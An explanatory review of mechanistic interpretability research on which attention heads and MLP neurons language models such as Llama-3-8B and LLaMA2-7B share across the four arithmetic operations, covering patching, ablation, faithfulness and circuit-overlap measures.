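# Which attention heads and neurons language models share across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division

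## What happens inside a language model when it completes "226 − 68 ="?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts, and simple arithmetic is one of its standard test cases. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so learns enough arithmetic to complete "226 − 68 =" with "158" without writing out any working. Researchers have traced a good deal of how this happens in open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect and change. The parts they study include attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another, and MLP neurons, which transform the information at each place. Some of these parts seem to matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and others for only one of the four, though findings about which parts are shared are not always consistent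 across studies.

### From the prompt to the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 − 68 =" as its running example, mostly in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. The four tokens here are the operand "226", the operator "−", the operand "68" and "=". For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting state at that token's position.

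Every layer then adds something to the state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream (a transformer is the network design that all these models share). At position $t$ and layer $l$,

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

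An attention head computes a vector from the state $x_j$ at each position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of those vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position $i$:

$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head copies from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one head and keep the rest.

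Each position has access only to itself and the positions before it, so nothing the model computes at "226" can depend on the minus sign or 68. At "68" the whole subtraction is available, and a model could in principle work out the answer there and pass it on, but Llama-3-8B doesn't appear to do this. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from the model's internal state, at each layer and position. The probes recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the final position, the "=", and only from layer 16 onward.

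The MLP (multilayer perceptron) of a layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \sum_{n} a_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_n$ is the output vector of neuron $n$, which is fixed after training, and $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, a number that depends on the incoming state. In a plain MLP, $a_n = \sigma(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{k}_n)$, where the dot product measures how well the incoming state matches the neuron's input pattern $\mathbf{k}_n$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that typically suppresses negative matches. The Llama 3 models add a second input pattern $\mathbf{g}_n$ and multiply the two matches, so $a_n = \sigma(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{g}_n)(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{k}_n)$, but the sum has the same form.

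*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the reading of a neuron as a pair, an input pattern that triggers it and an output vector that it then writes. Annotators looked at the text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. Neurons usually work in combination, though. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in roughly two thirds of cases or more, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

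Arithmetic has neurons of this sort too. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector favours the number tokens in that range. These include the correct answer, 158, but also wrong ones such as 157 and 163, so other neurons have to distinguish 158 from the rest.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the prediction. The whole process in Llama-3-8B is roughly as follows. Neurons in the first MLP add numerical features to the operands. Nikankin and colleagues describe one that responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and one that responds to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Head L2H2 (head 2 of layer 2) copies the operator to the final position,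 L15H13 copies the second operand, and L16H21 copies the first. The MLPs from layer 16 on use this information to produce 158.

Applying the unembedding to the state after a middle layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) did this for 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The correct sum first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yet the accuracy of probes trained to identify the sum rose sharply around layer 16 and was near-perfect from layer 19. The model seems to represent the sum for several layers before that representation resembles an output token.

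### One token or three

All of this assumes that "158" is one token. Llama-3-8B has a single token for every number up to about 1,000, while the limit is 520 in GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models. Experimenters therefore stay below these limits. Nikankin and colleagues drew operands between 0 and 300 and discarded every problem with a negative answer or an answer longer than one token. Most additions pass this filter, but 226 × 68 is 15,368, and any multiplication with a product up to 1,000 has at least one factor below 32. This restriction on operands could contribute to any apparent difference between multiplication and the other operations.

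The model has to produce several tokens for longer numbers. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 15,368 becomes "153" and "68". Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when commas forced the groups to start from the right instead.

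According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that this difference matters most in the output. A model with multi-digit tokens must have the full answer ready in one pass. A single-digit model completing 226 − 68 needs only the "1" in its first pass, so it only has to establish that the answer lies between 100 and 199. It can work out the 5 and the 8 in later passes.

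Their measurements on Gemma 2 9B, a single-digit model from Google, fit this. When the model predicted the hundreds digit of a sum or difference, a large share of its MLP neurons were sensitive to the operands' hundreds digits and none to their units digits. Computing the result is a different task in the two kinds of model, so a finding about shared neurons in Llama-3-8B may not carry over to Gemma or Qwen.

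### The two-stage account

The idea that attention heads deliver information and MLPs compute the result comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). They studied four models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B, and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They used questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", with six wordings per operator, and put two solved examples before each question.

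They used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, stored the output of an MLP or a whole attention layer at some position, and inserted it while the model processed a second prompt. Then they measured how far the probabilities shifted from the second prompt's result towards the first's. The difference between the two prompts determined what they could learn.

When the operands changed but the operator stayed the same, large effects appeared in the first MLP at the operands' positions, in attention layers 11 to 18 at the final position, and in the MLPs around layer 20 at the final position. When the operator changed but the operands stayed the same (the sum of 11 and 7, then their product), effects appeared again at the same final-position sites. Information about both the operands and the operator therefore passes through those sites. These results alone don't show whether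 a component moves information or computes the answer, since one that carries the operand 68 and one that carries the answer 158 would both show an effect.

In the third comparison, designed to separate them, Stolfo and colleagues paired prompts with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping the output of a component that carries operands should still have an effect, because the operands have changed, while swapping the output of one that writes only the result should have almost none. The attention layers kept their pattern of effects, with the peak at layer 13, but the effect of the late MLPs dropped sharply.

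To put a number on the drop, they computed the share of the total MLP effect that belongs to the second half of the layers at the final position:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{late, final}} \log(\text{IE}(m)+1)}{\sum_{m \in \text{all MLPs}} \log(\text{IE}(m)+1)}$$

where $\text{IE}(m)$ is the shift that patching MLP $m$ causes. When the result stayed fixed, this share fell from 40.2% to 4.4% in GPT-J, from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia, from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA and from 33.5% to 7.4% in Goat. It also fell, from 27.8% to 4.5%, when GPT-J received its numbers as words. (For the operator swap in GPT-J the share was 31.4%.) LLaMA 7B reads digit by digit, so for LLaMA and Goat the test covered only results of a single digit.

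The agreement across models is good evidence that late MLPs write information about the result. However, the stages overlap more than the summary suggests. With the result fixed, the largest remaining MLP effects at the final position in GPT-J came from layers 14 to 18, so some MLPs process the operands while attention is still moving them to that position.

Later work on Llama-3-8B has narrowed down the layers in which the operands reach the final position. Baeumel and colleagues varied one operand at a time in additions and found that the second operand arrives at layer 15 and the first at layer 16, the layers of the two heads that copy them. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this account by removing the computation it treats as unnecessary. In layers 0 to 14, they replaced the state at each position with an average over many prompts that had the same token at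 that position and other operands elsewhere. They let the final position attend to the others only in layers 15 and 16, so the later layers had to compute from the final position's state alone.

They found these settings on sums of three numbers and then applied them to two-operand problems. Of the problems that the full Llama-3-8B solves, the stripped-down version still solved 99% of subtractions, 89% of divisions, 85% of additions and 71% of multiplications. They averaged over prompts with the same operator, so information about the operator could still reach the final position before layer 15, as it would through L2H2. The experiment therefore shows when information about the operands moves, but not when information about the operator does.

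The two-layer window is also specific to Llama. Pythia-6.9B needed seven layers of transfer and GPT-J needed eight, and their stripped-down versions kept between 44% and 79% of the correct answers, depending on the operation. Even in Llama, the scheme failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, so it describes bare expressions and simple phrasings like "The sum of 3 and 4 is".

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) read off the most likely token after each attention layer and each MLP. The first operand was the most likely token after at least one attention layer in 49% of cases, while neither operand ever was after an MLP. This supports the view that attention carries the operand information. But its authors had expected to see both operands, and they suggest that the model may treat one as an explicit argument and represent the other only implicitly. The result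 could also have an explanation that assumes less, since information can be present in the state without appearing as the most likely output token, as Yan's probes show for sums.

### Three ways to arrange four operations

Stolfo and colleagues also plotted the late-MLP effect for each operator separately. In GPT-J it peaked at layer 19 for all four. The height of the peak varied, which they linked to the model's accuracy on each operation (83% for multiplication and 41% for division). They took the shared peak as a sign that one part of the model matters for every operator. But a layer contains thousands of neurons, so the four operations could all use the same layer without sharing any neurons. They also patched each attention layer as a whole and left the study of individual heads to future work.

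So the two-stage account is compatible with at least three arrangements. The model could have one circuit (a set of heads and MLP components that together perform the task) that takes the operator as an input alongside the operands. It could have four circuits, one per operation, at similar depths. Or the operations could share the heads that bring the operands and the operator to the final position, then use different neurons there. Nikankin and colleagues in effect assume this last arrangement, since they analyse the heads as one circuit and the neurons as four.

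The arrangements come apart when researchers remove a component, a procedure they call ablation:

| Arrangement | Remove a head that copies an operand | Remove a head that copies the operator | Remove a group of important late neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit with the operator as input | All four operations fail | All four suffer, perhaps with answers to the wrong operation (294 for 226 − 68) | All four suffer |
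| Four separate circuits | One operation fails | One operation fails | One operation suffers |
| Shared transport, separate computation | All four operations fail | All four suffer, perhaps with answers to the wrong operation | One operation suffers |

Results from the heads alone therefore can't distinguish a single circuit from shared transport with separate computation; results from the late neurons are needed. The table refers to "a group" of neurons because each one adds so little to the sum that removing just one might have no noticeable effect under any arrangement. Real models can also fall between the rows, for instance if some neurons serve addition and subtraction but not multiplication. Uneven damage is also weaker evidence for separate parts than it looks. GPT-J already gets most divisions wrong, so a small disturbance to a fully shared component could ruin its division and leave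 its multiplication mostly intact.

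## How do researchers test whether two operations share a component?

A component counts as shared if changing its output changes the model's answers in two or more operations. Researchers usually measure how much each head or neuron matters to each operation and compare the results. They can also remove the components that addition needs and test whether the model can still subtract. The results depend a good deal on how they change a component's output, which prompts they compare, and how large an effect must be for a component to count as important.

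### Replacing one output

Nikankin and colleagues located the important heads and MLPs in Llama-3-8B by activation patching, which Stolfo and colleagues had used on whole attention layers. For example, they took a head's output on a second, counterfactual prompt, "21 + 17 =", with the answer $r' = 38$, and inserted it while the model processed "226 − 68 =", with the answer $r = 158$. Their measure of the effect also comes from Stolfo and colleagues. It is the average of two relative changes: the rise in the probability of 38, as a fraction of its value before the patch, and the fall in the probability of 158, as a fraction of its value after the patch. If $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it, this simplifies to

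$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1$$

A patch scores 0 if it changes nothing, and 1 if it doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158. Nikankin and colleagues averaged the score over 100 prompts per operator, all of which the model answered correctly.

The score uses relative changes, so raising the probability of 38 from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds as much to it as lowering the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.09. A few prompts with tiny starting probabilities could therefore dominate the average. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since the same components ranked highest when Nikankin and colleagues used logits instead.

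Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend including a measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as the difference between the two answers' logits. Most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and accuracy doesn't change until the top token changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that probability can fail to detect components that work against the correct answer. If the correct answer already has a probability of 0.98, removing such a component can hardly raise it.

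### Following only some routes

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including everything that later layers do with its output. Path patching isolates part of that effect. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, applied it to LLaMA2-7B, an earlier Meta model, using sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". They stored the output of every head and MLP on both the original and the counterfactual sentence. Then they replaced one component's output with its counterfactual value, held all the others at their original values, and recorded the relative change in the correct answer's logit:

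$$s_n = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{original}}}$$

They averaged this over sentence pairs and called a head "key" if patching it lowered the logit by more than 5%.

If researchers freeze everything else, they measure only the component's direct effect on the output. An early head that passes the operator to later MLPs could have a large total effect but almost no direct effect. This version of the method might therefore miss a head like L2H2 in Llama-3-8B. Researchers can avoid this by letting the late MLPs respond to the change while freezing the rest.

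### Removing a component

Ablation needs no second prompt for each test. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average over many prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) cites earlier advice against zero ablation because it can break a model even when the ablated parts are unimportant. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on every prompt. It carries no information about any particular problem, but training has adjusted the later layers to its constant contribution, so setting it to zero may disturb them.

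Mean ablation leaves the constant part in place, but what it removes from a head depends on which prompts are averaged, and this differs between studies. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all four operators in equal numbers. This removes information about which operator is in the prompt but keeps whatever all arithmetic prompts have in common. Zhang and colleagues averaged over sentences without any calculation, which removes that common part too. Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same operator, which keeps even the information about the operator.

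The choice of ablation also affects which components a search finds. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) searched for circuits in one small model with both kinds of ablation and found notably different components with each.

### Keeping a set and removing it

Researchers can ask two things about a set of components: whether it is enough for the task, and whether the model needs it. To test sufficiency, they keep the set and ablate everything else. The usual score is faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues define for a circuit $c$ as

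$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is its value when only the circuit is intact, $NL(\emptyset)$ its value when every component is mean-ablated, and $NL(M)$ its value in the full model, which is 1 for any prompt the model answers correctly. If $NL(\emptyset)$ is 0.5 and $NL(c)$ is 0.98, the faithfulness is 0.48/0.5, or 0.96.

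Nikankin and colleagues report an average normalised logit of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit, but this doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the problems right. A normalised logit of 0.98 on a prompt means that a wrong token has a higher logit than the right one, so the circuit could score close to 1 on many prompts and still answer them incorrectly.

To test necessity, researchers remove the set and leave the rest of the model alone. Removing almost anything does some harm, so they need a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the set $S$ with a random set $R$ from outside it that has the same number of heads and MLPs:

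$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{without } R) - \text{acc}(\text{without } S)}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

If the full model's accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 81% when the random set is removed and to 18% when the circuit is removed, the necessity is 0.7. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control. When they removed heads in order of measured effect, accuracy fell sharply, but when they removed heads in random order, it changed by no more than about 2%.

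A head that copies the first operand may be necessary without being sufficient, because the model also needs a head that copies the second. If two heads both copy the first operand, each may be unnecessary because the other can supply it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching can test for both necessity and sufficiency. Inserting a component's counterfactual output into an ordinary run tests whether the component is necessary, and inserting its original output into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

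### What the counterfactual can reveal

If a head has the same output on both prompts, swapping one output for the other changes nothing, however important the head is. So the difference between the prompts limits which heads an experiment can find. For "42 plus 34", it works out roughly like this:

| Counterfactual | What changes | Heads it can reveal | Heads it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 plus 23" | The operands | Heads that copy an operand | Heads that copy the operator |
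| "42 minus 34" | The operator | Heads that copy the operator | Heads that copy an operand whatever the operator |
| "42 nothing 34" | Whether there is a calculation | Heads that copy the operator, or that respond only when there is a calculation | Heads that copy any number, calculation or not |

An experiment that changes only the operands can't detect the heads that carry the operator, so it may find the same few heads for all four operations. Researchers may also miss the heads that copy operands, which are the most likely to be shared, if they change only the operator.

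Zhang and colleagues used the "nothing" version so that the measured effect would reflect the calculation and not the grammar of the sentence. Many of the heads they found attend strongly to the operands, even though 42 and 34 appear in both sentences, so the output of these heads must depend on more than the two numbers. Perhaps they attend to numbers mainly when a word like "plus" is present. But some heads may be responding to the odd English of "42 nothing 34". This comparison alone also can't separate a head that serves only addition from one that serves any calculation, so researchers have to repeat it with "minus", "times" and "divided by" and compare the results.

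Nikankin and colleagues give the example of replacing "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =", which changes both the operands and the operator. Comparing such a pair can reveal both kinds of head but doesn't distinguish between them, so they looked at which token each head attends to. Researchers can also add random noise to the model's representation of the prompt instead of writing a second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* advises against this because the noise can put the model into states that never occurred in training.

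### Counting what two sets have in common

Suppose a researcher has picked the ten most important heads for addition and the ten most important for subtraction, and six heads are in both sets. The two sets contain 14 different heads between them, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 6/14, or 0.43. Yet 60% of each set is shared. In general, if two sets of size $k$ have $s$ members in common, then

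$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{2k - s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s}{k} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

An IoU is lower than the shared fraction unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. Nikankin and colleagues report an average IoU of 54% for the neurons of different operations, which corresponds to a shared fraction of about 70%.

IoU can also be misleadingly low when the sets differ in size. If one operation needs 6 heads and another needs 20, their IoU can't exceed 0.30, even if all 6 heads are among the 20. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also report intersection over minimum, the number of shared components divided by the size of the smaller set, which would be 1 in this case.

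Some overlap will occur by chance. If each set consists of $k$ components drawn at random from $N$, each member of one set has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the other, so they share $k^2/N$ on average. For two sets of ten from the 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B, that is about 0.1 heads, and six would be far more than chance. For two sets of ten from its 32 MLPs, it is about 3. Stolfo and colleagues compared the top 400 of 4,096 neurons across different kinds of question, where chance alone gives 39 shared neurons, or 9.8% of each set. (That is a shared fraction; the matching IoU is only about 0.05.)

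Overlap above chance is weak evidence, though, because some components matter to almost everything a model does. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. They used two methods that estimate patching effects without running every patch. With one method, the heads and MLPs selected for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. The two methods' selections for the *same* task had an average IoU of only 0.23. So an IoU of 0.5 between addition and subtraction would mean little without a comparison to an unrelated task. Researchers also need to use the same method for both operations to compare them fairly.

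### Why overlap is weak evidence

An overlap score gives every component the same weight. If two operations each use ten heads and share six, the IoU is 0.43 whether the heads with the largest effect on the output are among the six they share or the four they don't. The score also ignores how the components are connected. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied language models that grade text and found that tasks overlapped much more in their components than in the connections between them.

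Hanna and colleagues tested how well overlap predicts whether one task's circuit can perform another task. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they ran each task through the circuits of the others. Overall, component overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86). But every pair of tasks had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least about 0.25, including many pairs whose circuits were almost useless for each other's task.

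Intermediate IoU values were the least informative. For example, one task was to name the country of a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and another was to name the category of an object ("diamonds, and other"). Their circuits had an IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. IoU, like any symmetric measure, can't show this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which may be why it scored higher on the other task.

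Mondorf and colleagues found a sharper mismatch in a small model they trained to edit strings of symbols. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had pairwise IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs of circuits. Yet none of the three circuits got more than 27% of the answers right on either of the other two tasks.

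### Testing one operation with another's components

These experiments already include a stronger test, in which researchers keep only the circuit for one operation and run another operation through it. If the addition circuit can also subtract, it must contain enough of the components subtraction needs. Researchers should run the test in both directions, because a large multiplication circuit might be able to add even if a small addition circuit can't multiply.

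The test is informative only when the two operations require different answers. Mondorf and colleagues' circuit for copying a string scored 0.64 for faithfulness on the swapping task, but most symbols in a swapped string are the same as in the copy, and on the symbols that differ it scored 0.01. Similarly, in a model that writes one digit at a time, the answers to 250 + 3 and 250 − 3 both begin with 2, so a circuit that always added would get the first digit of both right.

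If researchers replace the outputs of ablated parts with averages from addition prompts, those averages may carry the information that the operator is a plus sign, and a circuit that could have subtracted may add instead. A circuit may also score well on a task and still lack parts that affect the full model's behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that leaving out components that work against the right answer can raise faithfulness.

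The corresponding test of necessity is to remove one operation's components and measure another operation. In Li and Subramani's notation, the damage to task $A$ from removing the set for task $B$ is

$$\Delta_A^B = \text{acc}_A(\text{full model}) - \text{acc}_A(\text{without } B\text{'s set})$$

If removing the components selected for addition lowers subtraction accuracy as much as removing those selected for subtraction, the two sets aren't specific to either operation. Li and Subramani made this comparison across six tasks. With sets of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With sets of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Their other selection method gave differences of 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. These results would be expected if the tasks use the same MLPs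 but different neurons inside them.

It helps to split the sets and remove each part separately. In the example with ten heads per operation, the parts are the six shared heads, the four found only for addition, and the four found only for subtraction. Removing the six should harm both operations, and removing either group of four should harm only one. When Li and Subramani did this with pairs of their tasks, the components found only for addition behaved roughly as expected. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the supposedly task-specific components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they were found for, or more. A component's absence from a task's set is therefore poor evidence that the task doesn't need it.

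### Thresholds, backups and weak starting points

Whether a head counts as shared can depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Under a 5% threshold like the one Zhang and colleagues used, a head that lowers the logit by 5.1% in addition and 4.9% in subtraction would count as specific to addition. Comparing the measured effects directly avoids this problem, and repeating the analysis at several thresholds at least shows how much the result depends on the cutoff.

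Averaging over prompts hides variation between them. Li and Subramani picked out the top 10% of components for each prompt and checked which ones recurred in at least half the prompts of the same task. The recurring components typically made up 78% to 89% of a prompt's set for heads and whole MLPs, depending on the method, but only about 4% for neurons. Such low recurrence would make sense for arithmetic if neurons respond to narrow ranges of numbers, as the neuron for results between 150 and 180 does. It also means that two operations could appear to use different neurons partly because their test problems had different operands or results.

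Backup components can make an ablated component look less important than it is. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one heuristic type, such as those that respond to a certain range of results, accuracy on the relevant prompts fell by an average of only 29 percentage points from about 95%, partly because several types of neuron support each answer and the others were still active. If subtraction has a backup for some head and addition doesn't, removing the head will harm only addition, even though both operations normally use it. Removing groups of components reduces this risk, as does path patching, because the frozen components can't compensate for the change.

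Low starting accuracy makes comparisons between operations harder to interpret. Suppose an ablation reduces accuracy from 80% to 50% on multiplication and from 40% to 20% on division. Multiplication falls by more points, but division falls by a larger proportion, so either could count as the worse affected. Zhang and colleagues report the proportional drop for a set of word problems, describing a loss of 22.9 points from LLaMA2-7B's starting accuracy of 34.7% as a 66% drop.

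Nikankin and colleagues tested only problems that the model gets right, so every operation started at 100% accuracy. Some operations may still be easier to disrupt, since the correct answer's logit may be only slightly above the next candidate's in a typical division and far above it in a typical addition. Measuring this gap before and after the ablation would help to distinguish an operation that is easily disrupted from one that depends more on the ablated component.

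## Which attention heads serve all four operations, and which serve only one?

Llama-3-8B relies on the same three attention heads in all four operations: L16H21 for the first operand, L2H2 for the operator and L15H13 for the second operand. LLaMA2-7B also has a few heads that attend to the operands or the operator in every operation. Addition and subtraction need few heads beyond these. Multiplication seems to need many more, and the results for division differ between the two studies that compared the operations head by head.

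### Heads that carry the operands and the operator

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B on equations ("3 + 5 ="), statements ("The product of 3 and 2 is") and questions ("How much is 8 over 2?"). For addition alone, they generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates and kept those that the model completed correctly. To make a counterfactual for an equation, they replaced the operator with another symbol, so "3 + 5 =" became "3 < 5 =". LLaMA2 writes one digit at a time, so given "42 plus 34 is equal to 7", it only has to supply the 6.

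They patched each of the model's 1,024 heads at the final position. Most had almost no effect on the logit of the correct digit, and fewer than 5% had a substantial one. Patching L12H22 lowered the logit by 14.0%. In all four operations, the key heads, those above the 5% threshold, were mainly in layers 12 to 17. That range is only a rough guide, since five of the top ten heads they list for their arithmetic data lie outside it, including L11H8 and a head in layer 30.

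They then averaged the key heads' attention over 1,000 sentences. L12H22 and L13H11 attended mostly to the operands, while L14H2 and L11H8 attended mostly to the operator. This was true for all four operations, and for words as well as symbols. For example, L14H2 attended to "plus", "minus", "times" and "over". The MLPs' input was consistent with this pattern. Its similarity to the operands' token vectors was close to zero in the early layers, rose sharply between layers 12 and 17, and then declined.

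When Zhang and colleagues mean-ablated the key heads, accuracy fell by about 70%, so the heads matter to arithmetic as a whole. But a head could contribute much more to one operation than to another.

The paper's algorithm freezes every component except the patched one, but its appendix describes a version that also leaves the MLPs unfrozen. The appendix version fits the results better, because L14H2 and L11H8 attend to the operator and could hardly raise the logit of "6" except through the MLPs.

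Zhang and colleagues found the same heads when they repeated the search with exponentiation, writing the operator once as a symbol and once as "to the power of". Both versions gave the same five key heads. As before, L11H8 and L14H2 attended to the operator, and L12H22 and L13H11 attended to the operands. L15H15 also attended to the operands. Removing all five lowered accuracy by 66% with the symbol and 62% with the words. These heads therefore don't seem to depend on a fixed list of operators.

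Nikankin and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama-3-8B, but each of its three general heads attends to a single token, whereas L12H22 and L13H11 in LLaMA2-7B each attend to both operands.

A head that attends only to "68" could still carry more than the number 68. By layer 15, earlier heads may have moved information about "226 −" to that position, so L15H13 might copy something closer to "subtract 68 from 226". It would then have a different function in each operation. Nikankin and colleagues tested this possibility by setting to zero all earlier attention that moves information into the position L15H13 copies from. The circuit performed as well as before, so it needs only the second operand from this head, although the head may still carry other information in the intact model.

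The same test on L2H2 and L16H21 gave the same result. That result was almost inevitable for L16H21, because nothing else in the problem comes before the first operand.

A head that copies one operand may do so in several ways. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B into smaller units and found a group that became active on simple arithmetic prompts. Each unit fetched certain operands according to several unrelated patterns, much as heuristic neurons respond to particular ranges or digits. The paper's example is the addition "36 + 62 =", and it maps the units' activity over a grid of additions. Multiplication may use the same heads but different units within them.

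### Which operations share which heads

In LLaMA2-7B, addition and subtraction had almost the same key heads, although the sizes of the heads' effects differed. Multiplication and division had more key heads than addition and subtraction. Zhang and colleagues present this comparison as heat maps without an overlap score, so it is hard to tell how much the sets of heads overlap.

Nikankin and colleagues give a full list of these heads for Llama-3-8B. For each operation, they looked for the smallest set of heads that kept faithfulness high while all the MLPs stayed intact. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20 to reach a faithfulness of 0.90.

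| Operation | Number of heads | Faithfulness | Heads other than L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 | L5H3, L5H31, L14H12 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 | L13H21, L13H22, L14H12 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 | L5H30, L8H15, L9H26, L13H18, L13H21, L13H22, L14H12, L14H13, L15H8, L15H14, L15H15, L16H3, L17H24, L17H26, L18H16, L20H2, L22H1 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 | L5H31, L15H14, L18H16 |

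Nikankin and colleagues don't count the overlaps, but they follow from the list. The four circuits contain 22 different heads, about 2% of the model's 1,024. They divide up as follows:

| Circuits that include the head | Number of heads | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | L2H2, L15H13, L16H21 |
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication | 1 | L14H12 |
| Subtraction and multiplication | 2 | L13H21, L13H22 |
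| Multiplication and division | 2 | L15H14, L18H16 |
| Addition and division | 1 | L5H31 |
| Multiplication only | 12 | L5H30, L8H15, L9H26, L13H18, L14H13, L15H8, L15H15, L16H3, L17H24, L17H26, L20H2, L22H1 |
| Addition only | 1 | L5H3 |

No head appears only in subtraction's circuit or only in division's. All six of subtraction's heads are also in multiplication's circuit. Because that circuit is so much larger, the IoU of the two is only 0.30, lower than that of addition and subtraction:

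| Pair of operations | Heads in common | IoU | Share of the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 4 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Addition and division | 4 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Subtraction and division | 3 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Subtraction and multiplication | 6 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Multiplication and division | 5 | 0.24 | 83% |
| Addition and multiplication | 4 | 0.18 | 67% |

Two random sets of six heads would share about 0.04 heads on average, so all of these overlaps are far above chance. But most of the overlap comes from the three general heads. Without them, subtraction and division share no heads, and addition shares one head with subtraction and one with division. The close match between addition and subtraction in LLaMA2-7B therefore doesn't appear in these lists for Llama-3-8B.

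The differences between operations may be smaller than these lists suggest. Each list gives one set of heads that is enough for an operation, but another set might work about as well. For example, the model might subtract about as well with L5H3 and L5H31 in place of L13H21 and L13H22. Running subtraction through addition's circuit would test this, but Nikankin and colleagues report each circuit's faithfulness only on its own operation.

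The 12 heads found only in multiplication's circuit aren't necessarily specific to multiplication. Addition's list stops at six heads because six are enough, but other heads could still have some effect on addition.

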